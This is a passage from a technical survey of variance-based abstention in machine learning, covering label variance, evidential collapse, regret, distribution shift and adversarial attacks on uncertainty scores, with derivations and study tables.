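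The score was also entropy, not variance. But the epistemic part of the entropy, which reflects disagreement between passes, was close to zero for correct and wrong decisions alike, so the variance across passes must have been very small too. Solkhan and colleagues explain that the network's errors were stable from pass to pass. The study therefore shows a reversal in entropy but little or no signal in disagreement.

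Part of the reversal may come from the network's decision threshold. The network reports a cough only when the probability exceeds 0.7, but entropy is highest at 0.5, so entropy reflects how close the probability is to 0.5 rather than to the threshold. A recording with a probability of 0.5 is well inside "not cough" but has an entropy of 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.75 is barely classified as a cough and has an entropy of only 0.56.

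Another result in the study is hard to reconcile with the reversal. Solkhan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme, and chose a new decision threshold. Answering only the most confident half of the recordings then raised accuracy by more than 11 points over the baseline. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which inputs are the most confident, and averaging passes that nearly agree should hardly change this either. The new threshold would therefore have to explain the difference, but the published precision and recall imply that it changed about 1,260 decisions, while the two results differ by at least 1,750 errors in the answered half. The size of the reversal needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

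The network's internal representation did contain information about the errors. Solkhan and colleagues measured how far each recording's representation was from those of correctly detected coughs. This distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86, but the threshold that worked best on the validation half of the data gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 82.0% there and 34.3% on the test half.

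### Variance that follows the spread of training labels

If a model predicts the average of $k$ nearby training labels, and those labels have variance $s^2$, retraining it on fresh samples would change the prediction with a variance of about $s^2/k$. The prediction therefore varies more where similar training examples have different outcomes, and very little where they all have the same outcome, even if the new input is an exception and the prediction is wrong.

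Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, looked for this effect in gradient-boosted decision trees that predict the properties of molecules. One task was to predict lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and the other was to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. The abstention score for lipophilicity was the width of a predicted interval. For the blood–brain barrier task, it was in effect the variance of three models, which they trained on resampled data because changing only the random seed gave almost no variance.

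They also recorded each test molecule's novelty (its dissimilarity to the closest training molecule) and local label variance (the variance of its ten closest training molecules' labels). The table gives rank correlations averaged over 18 repetitions.

| Rank correlation between | Lipophilicity | Blood–brain barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Score and local label variance | 0.309 | 0.528 |
| Score and novelty | 0.184 | 0.158 |
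| Error and local label variance | 0.156 | 0.263 |
| Error and novelty | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Score and error | 0.157 | 0.377 |

Controlling for local label variance reduced the score's correlation with novelty to 0.067 and 0.047, so the score mostly followed the spread of the labels. It worked well on the blood–brain barrier task, where errors also followed label variance. The 10% of molecules with the highest scores had 4.83 times the average error rate and contained almost half of all the errors. The score was less useful on lipophilicity because errors there were more closely related to novelty, which it underweighted. Abstaining on 10% of those molecules caught only 1.65 times as many large errors as abstaining at random would.

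The test molecules were not strictly familiar data, since each had a core structure absent from the training set. Srivastava and Kassetty caution that local label variance is not the same as noise. Similar molecules can have very different properties for real chemical reasons, and novel molecules tend to have more varied neighbours, so the correlations can't fully separate the two explanations. The ensemble was also weak, as it consisted of three tree models.

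In their other result, a laboratory can afford to test 15% of the lipophilicity candidates and wants as many "hits" as possible, meaning molecules whose values would put them in the top fifth of the training data. Picking the molecules with the highest predictions gave a hit precision of 61.5%. Adding a variance gate, which first removed the fifth of the candidates with the highest ensemble variance, lowered it to 59.0%. Across 20 combinations of budget and share removed, the variance gate was never significantly better than picking without it and was significantly worse in 16. A gate based on interval width did equally badly.

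This is consistent with the finding that high-variance molecules have larger errors. When the gate rejects an uncertain molecule, the laboratory replaces it with one that has a lower prediction and is apparently less likely to be a hit. So a variance gate may not improve a selection of fixed size even if variance predicts error.

### Variance that collapses

In some models training itself can remove the differences in variance. An evidential classifier is a network that outputs, in a single pass, a distribution over the class probabilities. For $K$ classes it gives $K$ positive concentration parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution. With $\alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the mean and variance of the probability of class $k$ are

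$$\hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k)=\frac{\alpha_k(\alpha_0-\alpha_k)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}=\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

A large $\alpha_0$ stands for a lot of evidence and gives a narrow distribution. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki work out what happens when training fails in such a way that the mean becomes uniform while $\alpha_0$ keeps growing. If $\hat p_k=1/K$ for every class, then $\alpha_k=\alpha_0/K$, and substituting this gives

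$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k)=\frac{\frac1K\left(1-\frac1K\right)}{\alpha_0+1}=\frac{K-1}{K^2(\alpha_0+1)} .$$

Every class has the same variance, and only $\alpha_0$ could still differ between inputs. As $\alpha_0$ grows, the variance of every input goes to zero, whether the decision is correct or wrong. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki conclude that the inputs cannot be ordered. Small differences in $\alpha_0$ could still produce an ordering, but nothing in the formula ties that ordering to correctness.

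This collapse occurred on CIFAR-100 when a regularisation term was applied at full strength from the start, whereas the network learned normally when the term was phased in gradually. In the failed run, accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes, and the average $\alpha_0$ reached about $10^7$, which gives a variance of about $10^{-9}$ per class. A standard measure of calibration error was nevertheless lower than in the successful run (0.0025 against 0.075), because a confidence of 1% matches an accuracy of 1%. The paper's histograms show the effect on abstention. Correct and wrong decisions had visibly different variances after successful training, but under a near-uniform collapse the two distributions overlapped almost completely within a narrow range.

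A complete collapse is obvious to anyone who checks accuracy, but a partial one is harder to notice. The formula shows how a partial collapse could mislead. Suppose a two-class model gives one input a mean probability of 0.99 with $\alpha_0=10$, and another a mean of 0.5 with $\alpha_0=1{,}000$. Summed over both classes, the variance is 0.0018 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. If the system abstains when variance exceeds 0.001, it withholds the first decision, which the model considers nearly certain, and answers the second input, for which the model considers both classes equally likely.

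Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's ensemble method is meant to avoid this, because its $\alpha_0$ depends on how much 50 ordinary classifiers disagree. They compared this ensemble with two evidential classifiers on DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin images in seven classes. For each model, they chose the variance threshold that gave an error rate of about 10% on separate calibration images, then applied it to 1,002 test images.

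| Model | Full-coverage accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, "Digamma" version | 76.1% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 23% |
| Evidential, "Exponential" version | 75.2% | 55.8% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 79.7% | 70.0% | 89.9% | 35% |

(The last column is calculated from the other figures.) Abstaining on high variance raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points for all three models on this dataset. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki judge from the histograms that the ensemble separates correct from wrong decisions best. The table doesn't settle this, because the ensemble answered the most images but also began with the highest accuracy and let through the largest share of its errors.

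Variance can also shrink in models that are working well. If each member of an ensemble is the average of several networks, averaging removes much of the independent error and leaves the shared error, so $\rho$ rises towards 1 and the members agree more. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports this shrinkage in neural networks and in random forests. Widening small digit classifiers also reduced disagreement, which suggests that one large network behaves somewhat like an average of many. In these experiments the score also became modestly worse at ranking inputs, so a new threshold would not fully correct for the shrinkage, as it would if variance shrank by the same proportion everywhere.

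### Regret, and errors that no predictor could avoid

Low variance is sometimes appropriate even when the decision is wrong, because some outcomes are partly random. If 30% of the outcomes for a certain kind of input go against the prediction by chance, even the best possible predictor is wrong on 30% of those inputs, and well-trained versions of a model will agree with each other.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) defines regret as the expected loss of the learned predictor minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true distribution of outcomes. If the penalty is the regret for answering and a fixed $\delta$ for abstaining, the paper proves that the optimal rule is to abstain when the expected regret on the input exceeds $\delta$.

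Under squared error, this expected regret is exactly the variance of the predictions. Let $m_\theta$ be the expected outcome if the true parameters are $\theta$, and let $\bar m$ be its average over the model's posterior distribution, which is what the model predicts. For a given $\theta$, the regret is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(y-\bar m)^2\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[(y-m_\theta)^2\bigr]=(\bar m-m_\theta)^2 ,$$

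because the noise adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Averaging over $\theta$ gives the posterior variance of $m_\theta$. Under logarithmic loss the same calculation leads to mutual information.

A threshold on regret can accept inputs where the expected error is high. In Franc and Paplham's running example, the noise variance is $0.1+0.04(x+8)^2$ and the training inputs cluster around $x=0$. With enough of them, the regret at $x=0$ becomes small and the system answers there, although no predictor can have an expected squared error below 2.66 at that point. The rule is useful for deciding whether more training data would help, but it is the wrong rule for a user who wants few wrong answers.

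Variance matches regret less well when the loss is the number of errors. The expected regret is then the average of the members' top-class probabilities minus the top-class probability of their average prediction, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* notes that this is zero whenever all members favour the same class. All five passes on input D from the previous section favoured the same class, so its expected regret is zero, but its variance of 0.013 was above the threshold. The rule therefore abstains on D, although an error there is not especially likely and better knowledge would not change the decision.

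The defence also holds only if the prior and the model are right. The variance equals the regret expected under the model's own posterior, which otherwise differs from the true average regret. Franc and Paplham tested their rule on artificial cubic functions, where the model was given the exact prior and noise level. The rule achieved the lowest regret at every training-set size, but that information isn't available for any deep network. In the synthetic example from *Position*, there was almost no noise where the ensemble went wrong, so a better predictor could have avoided the error. The true regret was therefore high, but the variance was low. The cough detector's mistakes look similar, since people who listened to the recordings could tell that someone was counting aloud. In both cases, variance failed to estimate regret, in addition to failing to detect errors.

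Paplhám and colleagues measured regret and expected error on image datasets with several human labels per image, using the distribution of those labels as the truth. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, regret made up 69% of the expected loss, and the two measures ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A perfect estimate of regret would therefore also find the likely errors on this dataset, so unavoidable noise does little to explain why an ensemble would miss them.

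The two separated on some datasets when the networks learned from each image's full distribution of labels instead of a single label. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree images, this training cut regret from 59% to 23% of the expected loss and lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.52. The defence therefore applies best to models already close to the best possible predictor, where most of the remaining errors come from the outcomes.

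## Why does the overlap grow under distribution shift?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model or set its threshold and the data it is later applied to, such as images from a new scanner or temperatures above any on record. A shift can lower the model's accuracy, raise or lower the variances of correct and wrong decisions together, or make those variances similar. A fixed variance threshold that worked on the original data can fail in all three cases, but only the third removes the ranking that abstention depends on, with wrong decisions having higher variance than correct ones.

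### Three effects of a shift

In the earlier example, full-coverage accuracy is 80%, the mean log-variance is 0 for correct decisions and 2 for wrong ones, and the threshold is 1. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time while the threshold stays at 1.

| Change | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 95.5% | 0.92 |
| Full-coverage accuracy falls to 50% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 0.92 |
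| Both means fall by 1 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.92 |
| Both means rise by 1 | 40.5% | 98.9% | 0.92 |
| Mean for wrong decisions falls to 0 | 84.1% | 80.0% | 0.50 |

When only accuracy falls, variance separates correct from wrong decisions as well as before, but more of the accepted decisions are wrong because there are more wrong decisions overall. Lowering the threshold to 0 brings selective accuracy back to 95.6% but reduces coverage to only 26%.

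When both means fall, the model answers more inputs. An operator could easily mistake this for an improvement, although selective accuracy has dropped by seven points. Lowering the threshold by 1 fully restores selective accuracy in this case, but no threshold helps when the gap between the means closes.

An engineer can reset the coverage using only the variances of unlabelled inputs from the new data, but needs labels to measure how selective accuracy has changed. Real shifts tend to combine these effects, and some also change the mix of groups within a population, which matters when abstention helps one group and hurts another.

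### Models that agree where they have no data

Whether variance rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the versions of the model differ from each other. People usually hope it will rise, because training did not force the versions' predictions to match on those inputs.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on a curve with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, leaving a gap in the training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared dropout with a Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly over functions and becomes less certain farther from its training inputs. With 15, 50 and 150 training points, the intervals of the other two methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout interval had about the same width everywhere.

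In a two-dimensional version of the test, the training points lay only outside a circle, and the circle contained ripples that the models had never seen. The Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000, which gave them a similar fit in the training region. The dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance there was the same as outside. A variance threshold therefore could not have identified the region where the network failed.

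A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, where it switches off each unit with probability $q$ and scales up the others to compensate. If unit $j$ has activation $h_j(x)$ and output weight $w_j$, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,h_j(x)^2 .$$

The predictive variance at $x$ depends on how strongly the units respond to $x$, not directly on the number of training points nearby. The activations need not be larger in a gap between two well-covered regions than on either side of it.

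When Djupskås and colleagues changed the random seed, the fitted curves changed but the variance stayed flat. When they pooled the predictions of dropout networks trained from different seeds, the intervals widened where data were missing, because separately trained networks differ most there. Pooling requires about as much training as a deep ensemble, which removes the main attraction of dropout. They used toy problems and one dropout rate, and they say that rejecting the method altogether would require further experiments.

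Decision trees agree beyond their training data because a tree predicts the same value for every input past its last split. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating load of simulated buildings, which rises with the share of glazing. The training buildings had up to 25% glazing, and the test buildings had 40%. Two of the tree-based methods predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. For all five tree-based methods, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of cases.

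### Ensembles that still rank their errors

The engineering benchmark also has some of the best evidence that variance can remain informative under a severe shift. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of shift. The mildest is an ordinary random split. In the "soft" shift, the new data are concentrated towards one end of a physical variable's range but still overlap the training data. On five datasets, the "hard" shift is extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any in the training data. On the other two, the inputs overlap but their relation to the outcome changes. In one, jet engines develop a fault that was absent from training, and in the other, an air-quality sensor calibrated before December is used through the winter.

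The table shows whether wider intervals went with larger errors under hard shift. It gives the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the deep ensemble, the width is proportional to the predicted standard deviation, so it ranks inputs exactly as the variance does.

| Method | Median correlation across datasets | True values inside the 95% interval |
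|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.65 | 60% |
| Two tree-based quantile methods | 0.22–0.23 | 48–55% |
| Constant-width intervals ("Split CP") | About 0 | 48% |

On random splits, the ensemble's intervals contained 96% of the true values. Under the shift, its members disagreed more where they were wrong, but not by enough to match the size of their errors. The variance was therefore too low, but much of its ranking of inputs by error remained. A threshold chosen before the shift would let through much larger errors than intended, but abstaining on the 20% of inputs with the highest variance should still remove more than 20% of the large errors.

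Two other results limit what the 0.65 shows. The mean correlation was only 0.52, so the ranking must have been much worse on some datasets. The ensemble was also one of the least accurate methods under hard shift, with a typical error of 36% of the outcome's range, compared with 18% to 19% for most of the tree-based methods. Even if the ensemble ranks its errors well, a user who abstains on its high-variance predictions can still be left with larger errors than they would get from a more accurate method that ranks its errors poorly.

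In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, Doyle (2025) found an even stronger correlation in one case and almost none in two others. Twin networks estimate how much a treatment would change one person's outcome. They have a shared first part, the encoder, and separate output layers for treated and untreated people. Doyle built three synthetic problems with different amounts of shift and measured the rank correlation between the variance and the error in the estimated effect.

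| Problem | Shift | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of inputs inside a sine | Strong | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Polynomial | Moderate | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Sines plus a product term | Mild | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Doyle suggests that under strong shift the five networks learned different functions where data were sparse, while in the other two problems they converged on nearly the same solution, so they shared their remaining errors, as in the previous section. Dropout kept a moderate signal in all three problems because it keeps perturbing the network even when separate training runs agree. This explanation is plausible, but the problems differ in their functions as well as their levels of shift, so the experiment can't show that the shift caused the difference.

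Doyle also split the dropout variance by where in the network it arose. On the strong-shift problem, variance from the encoder correlated with the error at 0.53, while variance from the output layers correlated at about −0.05. Adding the two together therefore made the total variance correlate less strongly with the error than the encoder variance alone.

On a dataset of real twins, the correlation between total dropout variance and error was 0.78, and it rose to 0.90 when Doyle biased the sampling of the data to create a shift. Yet the variance was poor at detecting which twins were unlike the training data, with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.62. A score can evidently predict errors well but detect unfamiliar inputs poorly, so the two need separate tests.

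These dropout results look much better than the flat variance in the hole. Biased sampling thins out the data in a region without emptying it, which may explain some of the difference. By the formula above, the variance can also follow the error by chance, because it will do so whenever the units respond more strongly where the model is worse.

### Outcomes that change while the inputs stay the same

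A model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so if the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to the outcome changes, the distribution of variances over all inputs stays the same.

Suppose the example at the start of this section has two classes, and the true class flips for a randomly chosen fifth of the inputs. Full-coverage accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Selective accuracy at the old threshold falls from 95.5% to 77.3%, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.69. Coverage is still 70.5%, and a histogram of the variances would look the same. The old errors still have high variance, but most of the new ones have low variance because they come mostly from decisions that used to be correct.

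The air-quality sensor comes close to this case. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But when Lawal and colleagues checked the deep ensemble month by month, its 95% intervals contained only 77% to 84% of the true values from December to March. The drop came with the change of season, so it could not be seen in the months before December.

Changed relations reduced coverage less than extrapolation did in this benchmark. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, the intervals contained an average of 81% of true values on the two datasets with changed relations, compared with 46% on the five with extrapolation. But changed relations are harder to detect. The twelfth method compares new inputs with the training inputs and gives no usable interval where it has too little comparable data. It gave no usable interval for 98% of the extrapolated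 points, but for only 37% of the engine data and 68% of the winter air data.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) similarly distinguishes missing data from missing context. A film recommender is missing data when a new user has rated too few films, and missing context when a user has rated plenty of films but their taste has since changed. The paper models the outcome as $f(x)+g(x,t)$ plus noise, where $f$ is the stable part and $g$ varies with time or circumstances. More observations improve the estimate of $f$, but the number of past observations contains no information about $g$.

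Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using a model that predicts how a user will rate a film. Doku held out entire users in one test and entire films in another, and in a third trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The main confidence score was a count of past ratings. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the answered cases, so lower is better.

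| Test and score | 0% withheld | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users, counts | 1.057 | 1.034 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.015 | 1.012 |
| New films, counts | 1.068 | 1.067 | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.062 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings, counts | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, random | 1.027 | 1.028 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings, time since last ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
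| Later ratings, ensemble disagreement | 1.024 | 1.014 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.001 |

Abstaining on low counts helped with new users and, very slightly, with new films. On later ratings it helped at first, but with a quarter of the cases withheld, the error was higher than with no abstention or with random abstention.

However, the count is the score that failed here. The standard deviation across five models trained from different seeds, shown in the last row, had the best results of any score on later ratings. This experiment is therefore evidence against simple counts under drift and mild evidence for predictive variance. The improvement is small, about 2% of the error, and comes from a single split of one dataset. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under missing context comes mainly from this one case.

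Doku also tried to make the counts useful again by re-estimating the link between confidence and accuracy on each block of 5,000 ratings before moving to the next. Over the three blocks with an earlier block to learn from, the average error with 15% withheld was 1.028 with this recalibration and 1.029 without it. This fits the last row of the first table, since a new threshold can't restore an ordering the score has lost.

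### When accuracy collapses

Severe corruption of the inputs causes a different problem, because a model that is nearly always wrong makes few correct predictions for abstention to separate from the errors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with 16 image encoders, most of them trained on satellite or everyday photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output for four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, and abstained on the 10% of images with the lowest top-class probability.

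The gain in accuracy from abstaining shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. It fell slightly below zero for one encoder under cloud and for three under sensor noise. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't avoid errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Part of this decline occurs because withholding a fixed share of images can raise accuracy less when accuracy is lower. If a model's accuracy is $p$ and a perfect score withholds only errors, withholding 10% of images raises accuracy to $p/0.9$, a gain of $p/9$. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, the heaviest. A perfect score would therefore have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on clean images, but by only 3.8 at the third level and 1.7 at the fifth.

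Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess area, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area that a perfect ranking would give. A random ranking has an expected excess area of $-p\ln p$, so comparing the reported excess area with this value gives a rough estimate of how much of the signal was left.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Excess area | Excess area of a random ranking | Ratio |
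|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracies. Accuracy varied between encoders and datasets, so the true ratios are somewhat higher.)

A ratio of 0% would mean a perfect ranking and 100% a random one. The ranking clearly got worse, and by more than the fall in accuracy can explain. But some signal probably survived at the third level of cloud, even though the small gain from abstaining on 10% suggests that almost none did.

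This study used top-class probability as its score, so its results bear on variance only indirectly, but the proposed cause may apply to variance too. Under corruption, the internal representations of encoders trained on satellite images changed less than those of encoders trained on everyday photographs. The satellite encoders' classifiers also made more confident errors on images whose representation had moved a lot (14% of test images, compared with 6%). If the encoder's output barely changes, a classifier on top of it is unlikely to become less confident, and several classifiers on top of the same encoder are unlikely to start disagreeing. Lehmann and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and one of their encoders is a counterexample because its representation was stable but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

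### Dropout scores on unfamiliar text

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested abstention on new kinds of text, using dropout variance as one of the scores. They trained multilingual BERT, a language model, to classify passages as simple or complex, using graded texts in five languages. They then tested it on passages from Wikipedia and Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children, and on Spanish news articles and their simplified versions. The training set contained no Spanish or Catalan. The average F1 score over the two classes fell from 0.83 on held-out text from the original source to 0.68 on the encyclopaedias and 0.67 on the news.

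The table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, after withholding the 15% of passages with the least favourable scores. The dropout scores use 20 passes.

| Test text | Top-class probability, one pass | Top-class probability, averaged over dropout passes | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original source | +4.33 | +4.35 | +4.63 |
| English encyclopaedias | +2.56 | +4.64 | +3.21 |
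| French encyclopaedias | +2.15 | +2.85 | +2.14 |
| Spanish encyclopaedias | +2.64 | +2.98 | +3.21 |
| Spanish news | −0.16 | +2.78 | +1.84 |
| Catalan encyclopaedias | −0.13 | +2.61 | +0.50 |

On the original English text, the choice of score hardly mattered. On unfamiliar text, the averaged probability performed best overall, which is the main reason Khallaf and Sharoff recommend dropout-based scores under shift. Variance came second in most cases. It beat or roughly matched the single-pass score everywhere, but on Catalan its gain was small and varied widely between training runs. The Spanish news results are even noisier because that test set has only 334 passages.

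Abstaining can keep improving accuracy by the same amount even when variance becomes worse at separating correct from incorrect decisions, because there are more errors to remove when accuracy is low. For English, the published figures imply that passages withheld for high variance were wrong about three times as often as the average passage on the original source, but only about 1.8 times as often on the encyclopaedias. On Catalan, the ratio was about 1.2. The overlap therefore grew even where abstaining still improved accuracy.

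### Which shifts preserve the signal?

The severity of a shift is a poor guide to how much the overlap grows. In Doyle's synthetic problems, the ensemble signal was strongest under the strongest shift and almost absent under the mildest. It seems to matter more whether the versions of the model can differ where the shift causes errors.

Ensembles of separately trained networks can preserve the signal when they extrapolate, because each network may continue a trend differently. The engineering benchmark and Doyle's strong-shift problem both support this, though the variance may be far too small relative to the new errors. Extrapolation is much more likely to destroy the signal when all versions follow the same rule outside the data, as trees do. Dropout passes through a single network are less predictable. They gave no useful signal across the hole in the data but a moderate or strong one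 in Doyle's experiments.

When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model makes new errors that variance doesn't directly reflect. Variance can still signal the kinds of errors the model made before the change, which may be why ensemble disagreement still helped on later film ratings. For corrupted images and unfamiliar text, the evidence suggests that uncertainty scores gradually get worse at separating correct from incorrect decisions, faster for some scores and languages than for others. But the image study did not measure variance, and the text study used only one kind of model, so neither establishes how corrupted or unfamiliar inputs can be before a variance threshold stops working.

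## Why can an attack remove the difference in variance?

The shifts in the previous section were accidental, but an attacker who can alter a model's inputs can look for changes that make the variance misleading. In most of the studies below, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels of an image but can't change the model or its training data.

### Variance depends on the input

A model computes its variance from the input, just as it computes its prediction, so changing the input can change both. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a case simple enough to write down. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance at input $x$ is

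$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ grows as training data accumulate. The first term is epistemic and rises as $x$ moves away from the training inputs, so an attacker can change it by moving $x$. The noise term is the same everywhere and out of the attacker's reach.

Arce and colleagues therefore expect attacks on the variance to achieve little when training data are plentiful. In their setting, with two independent inputs, $\sigma^2=1$ and 700 training points, moving a typical input outwards by a distance of 2 raises the variance from about 1.003 to 1.017. With ten training points it would rise from about 1.2 to 2.1. (They found that strongly correlated inputs make the attack work even with a large dataset.)

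The constant noise term doesn't affect how inputs rank by variance, and even the rise from 1.003 to 1.017 would put that input in the top 1%. Still, variance is a weak indicator of errors in such a model, because nearly all of its error is noise.

### Four possible outcomes

An attack can affect correct and wrong decisions differently. In the earlier example, the 800 correct decisions have a mean log-variance of 0, the 200 wrong ones have a mean of 2, and the threshold is 1.

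| Effect of the attack | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 95.5% | 0.92 |
| Wrong decisions look certain (their mean falls to 0) | 84.1% | 80.0% | 0.50 |
| Correct decisions look uncertain (their mean rises to 2) | 15.9% | 80.0% | 0.50 |
| Both at once | 29.5% | 43.0% | 0.08 |
| Half of the correct decisions become wrong, with no change in variance | 70.5% | 47.7% | 0.64 |

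An attacker can get wrong decisions past the threshold by making them look certain. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes someone trying to bankrupt a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident about. The attacker would want the model to be confident about people who will default.

An attacker can make correct decisions look uncertain to overload the people who handle withheld cases. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a doctor who has to recheck correct diagnoses. The attacker could also be the system's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that an operator can quietly deny service to chosen groups of users by inflating uncertainty for them, while overall performance stays strong. It proposes a way to audit the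 reported confidence.

The last row describes a side effect, since the attacker only wants wrong decisions and ignores the variance. As in the previous section's example of flipped classes, most of the new errors have low variance, and coverage doesn't change.

### Corrupting the ranking while accuracy stays the same

Galil and El-Yaniv showed early on that an attacker can do both at once without changing any decision. They tested pretrained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images under two threat models. The attacker either knows the network completely or sees only its predicted labels and uses other networks as stand-ins. In both cases the attacker needs the right answers or a good substitute for them, which is a serious obstacle to large-scale attacks.

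The table gives selective risk averaged over all coverages, when no pixel changes by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and score | No attack | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker knows the network | Random ranking | Worst possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, top-class probability | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| Five ResNet-50s, averaged top-class probability | 6.4% | 18.2% or 27.9% | 52.3% | 22.4% | 55.9% |
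| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 dropout passes | 9.5% | 21.3% | 62.3% | 28.3% | 64.0% |
| MobileNetV2, variance over 10 dropout passes | 12.0% | Not tested | 62.4% | 28.4% | 64.1% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.)

With full knowledge, the attack came close to the worst ranking that is mathematically possible. EfficientNet-B0 still had an accuracy of 77.7% at full coverage, but almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. (A sentence in the paper's introduction seems to put the error rate among confident predictions at only 20%, but the average risk of 55.3% is far too high for that.)

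An attacker who saw only the labels usually weakened the ranking without reversing it. The exception, at 27.9%, came from using stand-in models of the same architecture to attack the ensemble. Larger pixel changes also pushed EfficientNet-B0 past the random level, to 30.1%.

Training a network to abstain didn't protect it from the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version of SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain, on CIFAR-10. At 65% coverage, its error rate on the images it answered rose from 0.1% to 8.0%, which is higher than its 5.2% error rate when it answered every image.

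In the full-knowledge attacks on single networks, some of the changes to an image would disappear when someone saved it. An ordinary image file stores intensities in steps of about 0.004, and the average change was roughly half a step.

### Do the results carry over to variance?

Most of these experiments used top-class probability or entropy, but the last row of the table used variance, and the reversal there was just as complete. The attacker didn't have to target the variance. Changes designed to alter the top-class probability of one ordinary pass damaged the variance ranking more than changes designed to alter the variance itself, which raised the average risk to 45.3%.

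Part of this follows from the decomposition in the first section. Since $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the sum of an aleatoric part and $v(x)$, and neither can be negative,

$$v(x)\le \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

An attack that pushes the average top-class probability to 0.99 therefore forces the variance to 0.0099 or less, under the threshold of 0.01 from the earlier example. So an attack that makes wrong decisions look certain by top-class probability or entropy, averaged over the same passes, also makes them look certain by variance. But pushing the average towards 0.5 allows a high variance without requiring one, since every pass can give 0.5.

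Ledda and colleagues (2023) measured variance directly, on smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, reduced the variance to the order of $10^{-4}$ for dropout and $10^{-6}$ for an ensemble of five, without lowering accuracy. They concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, but that comparison did not include dropout variance.

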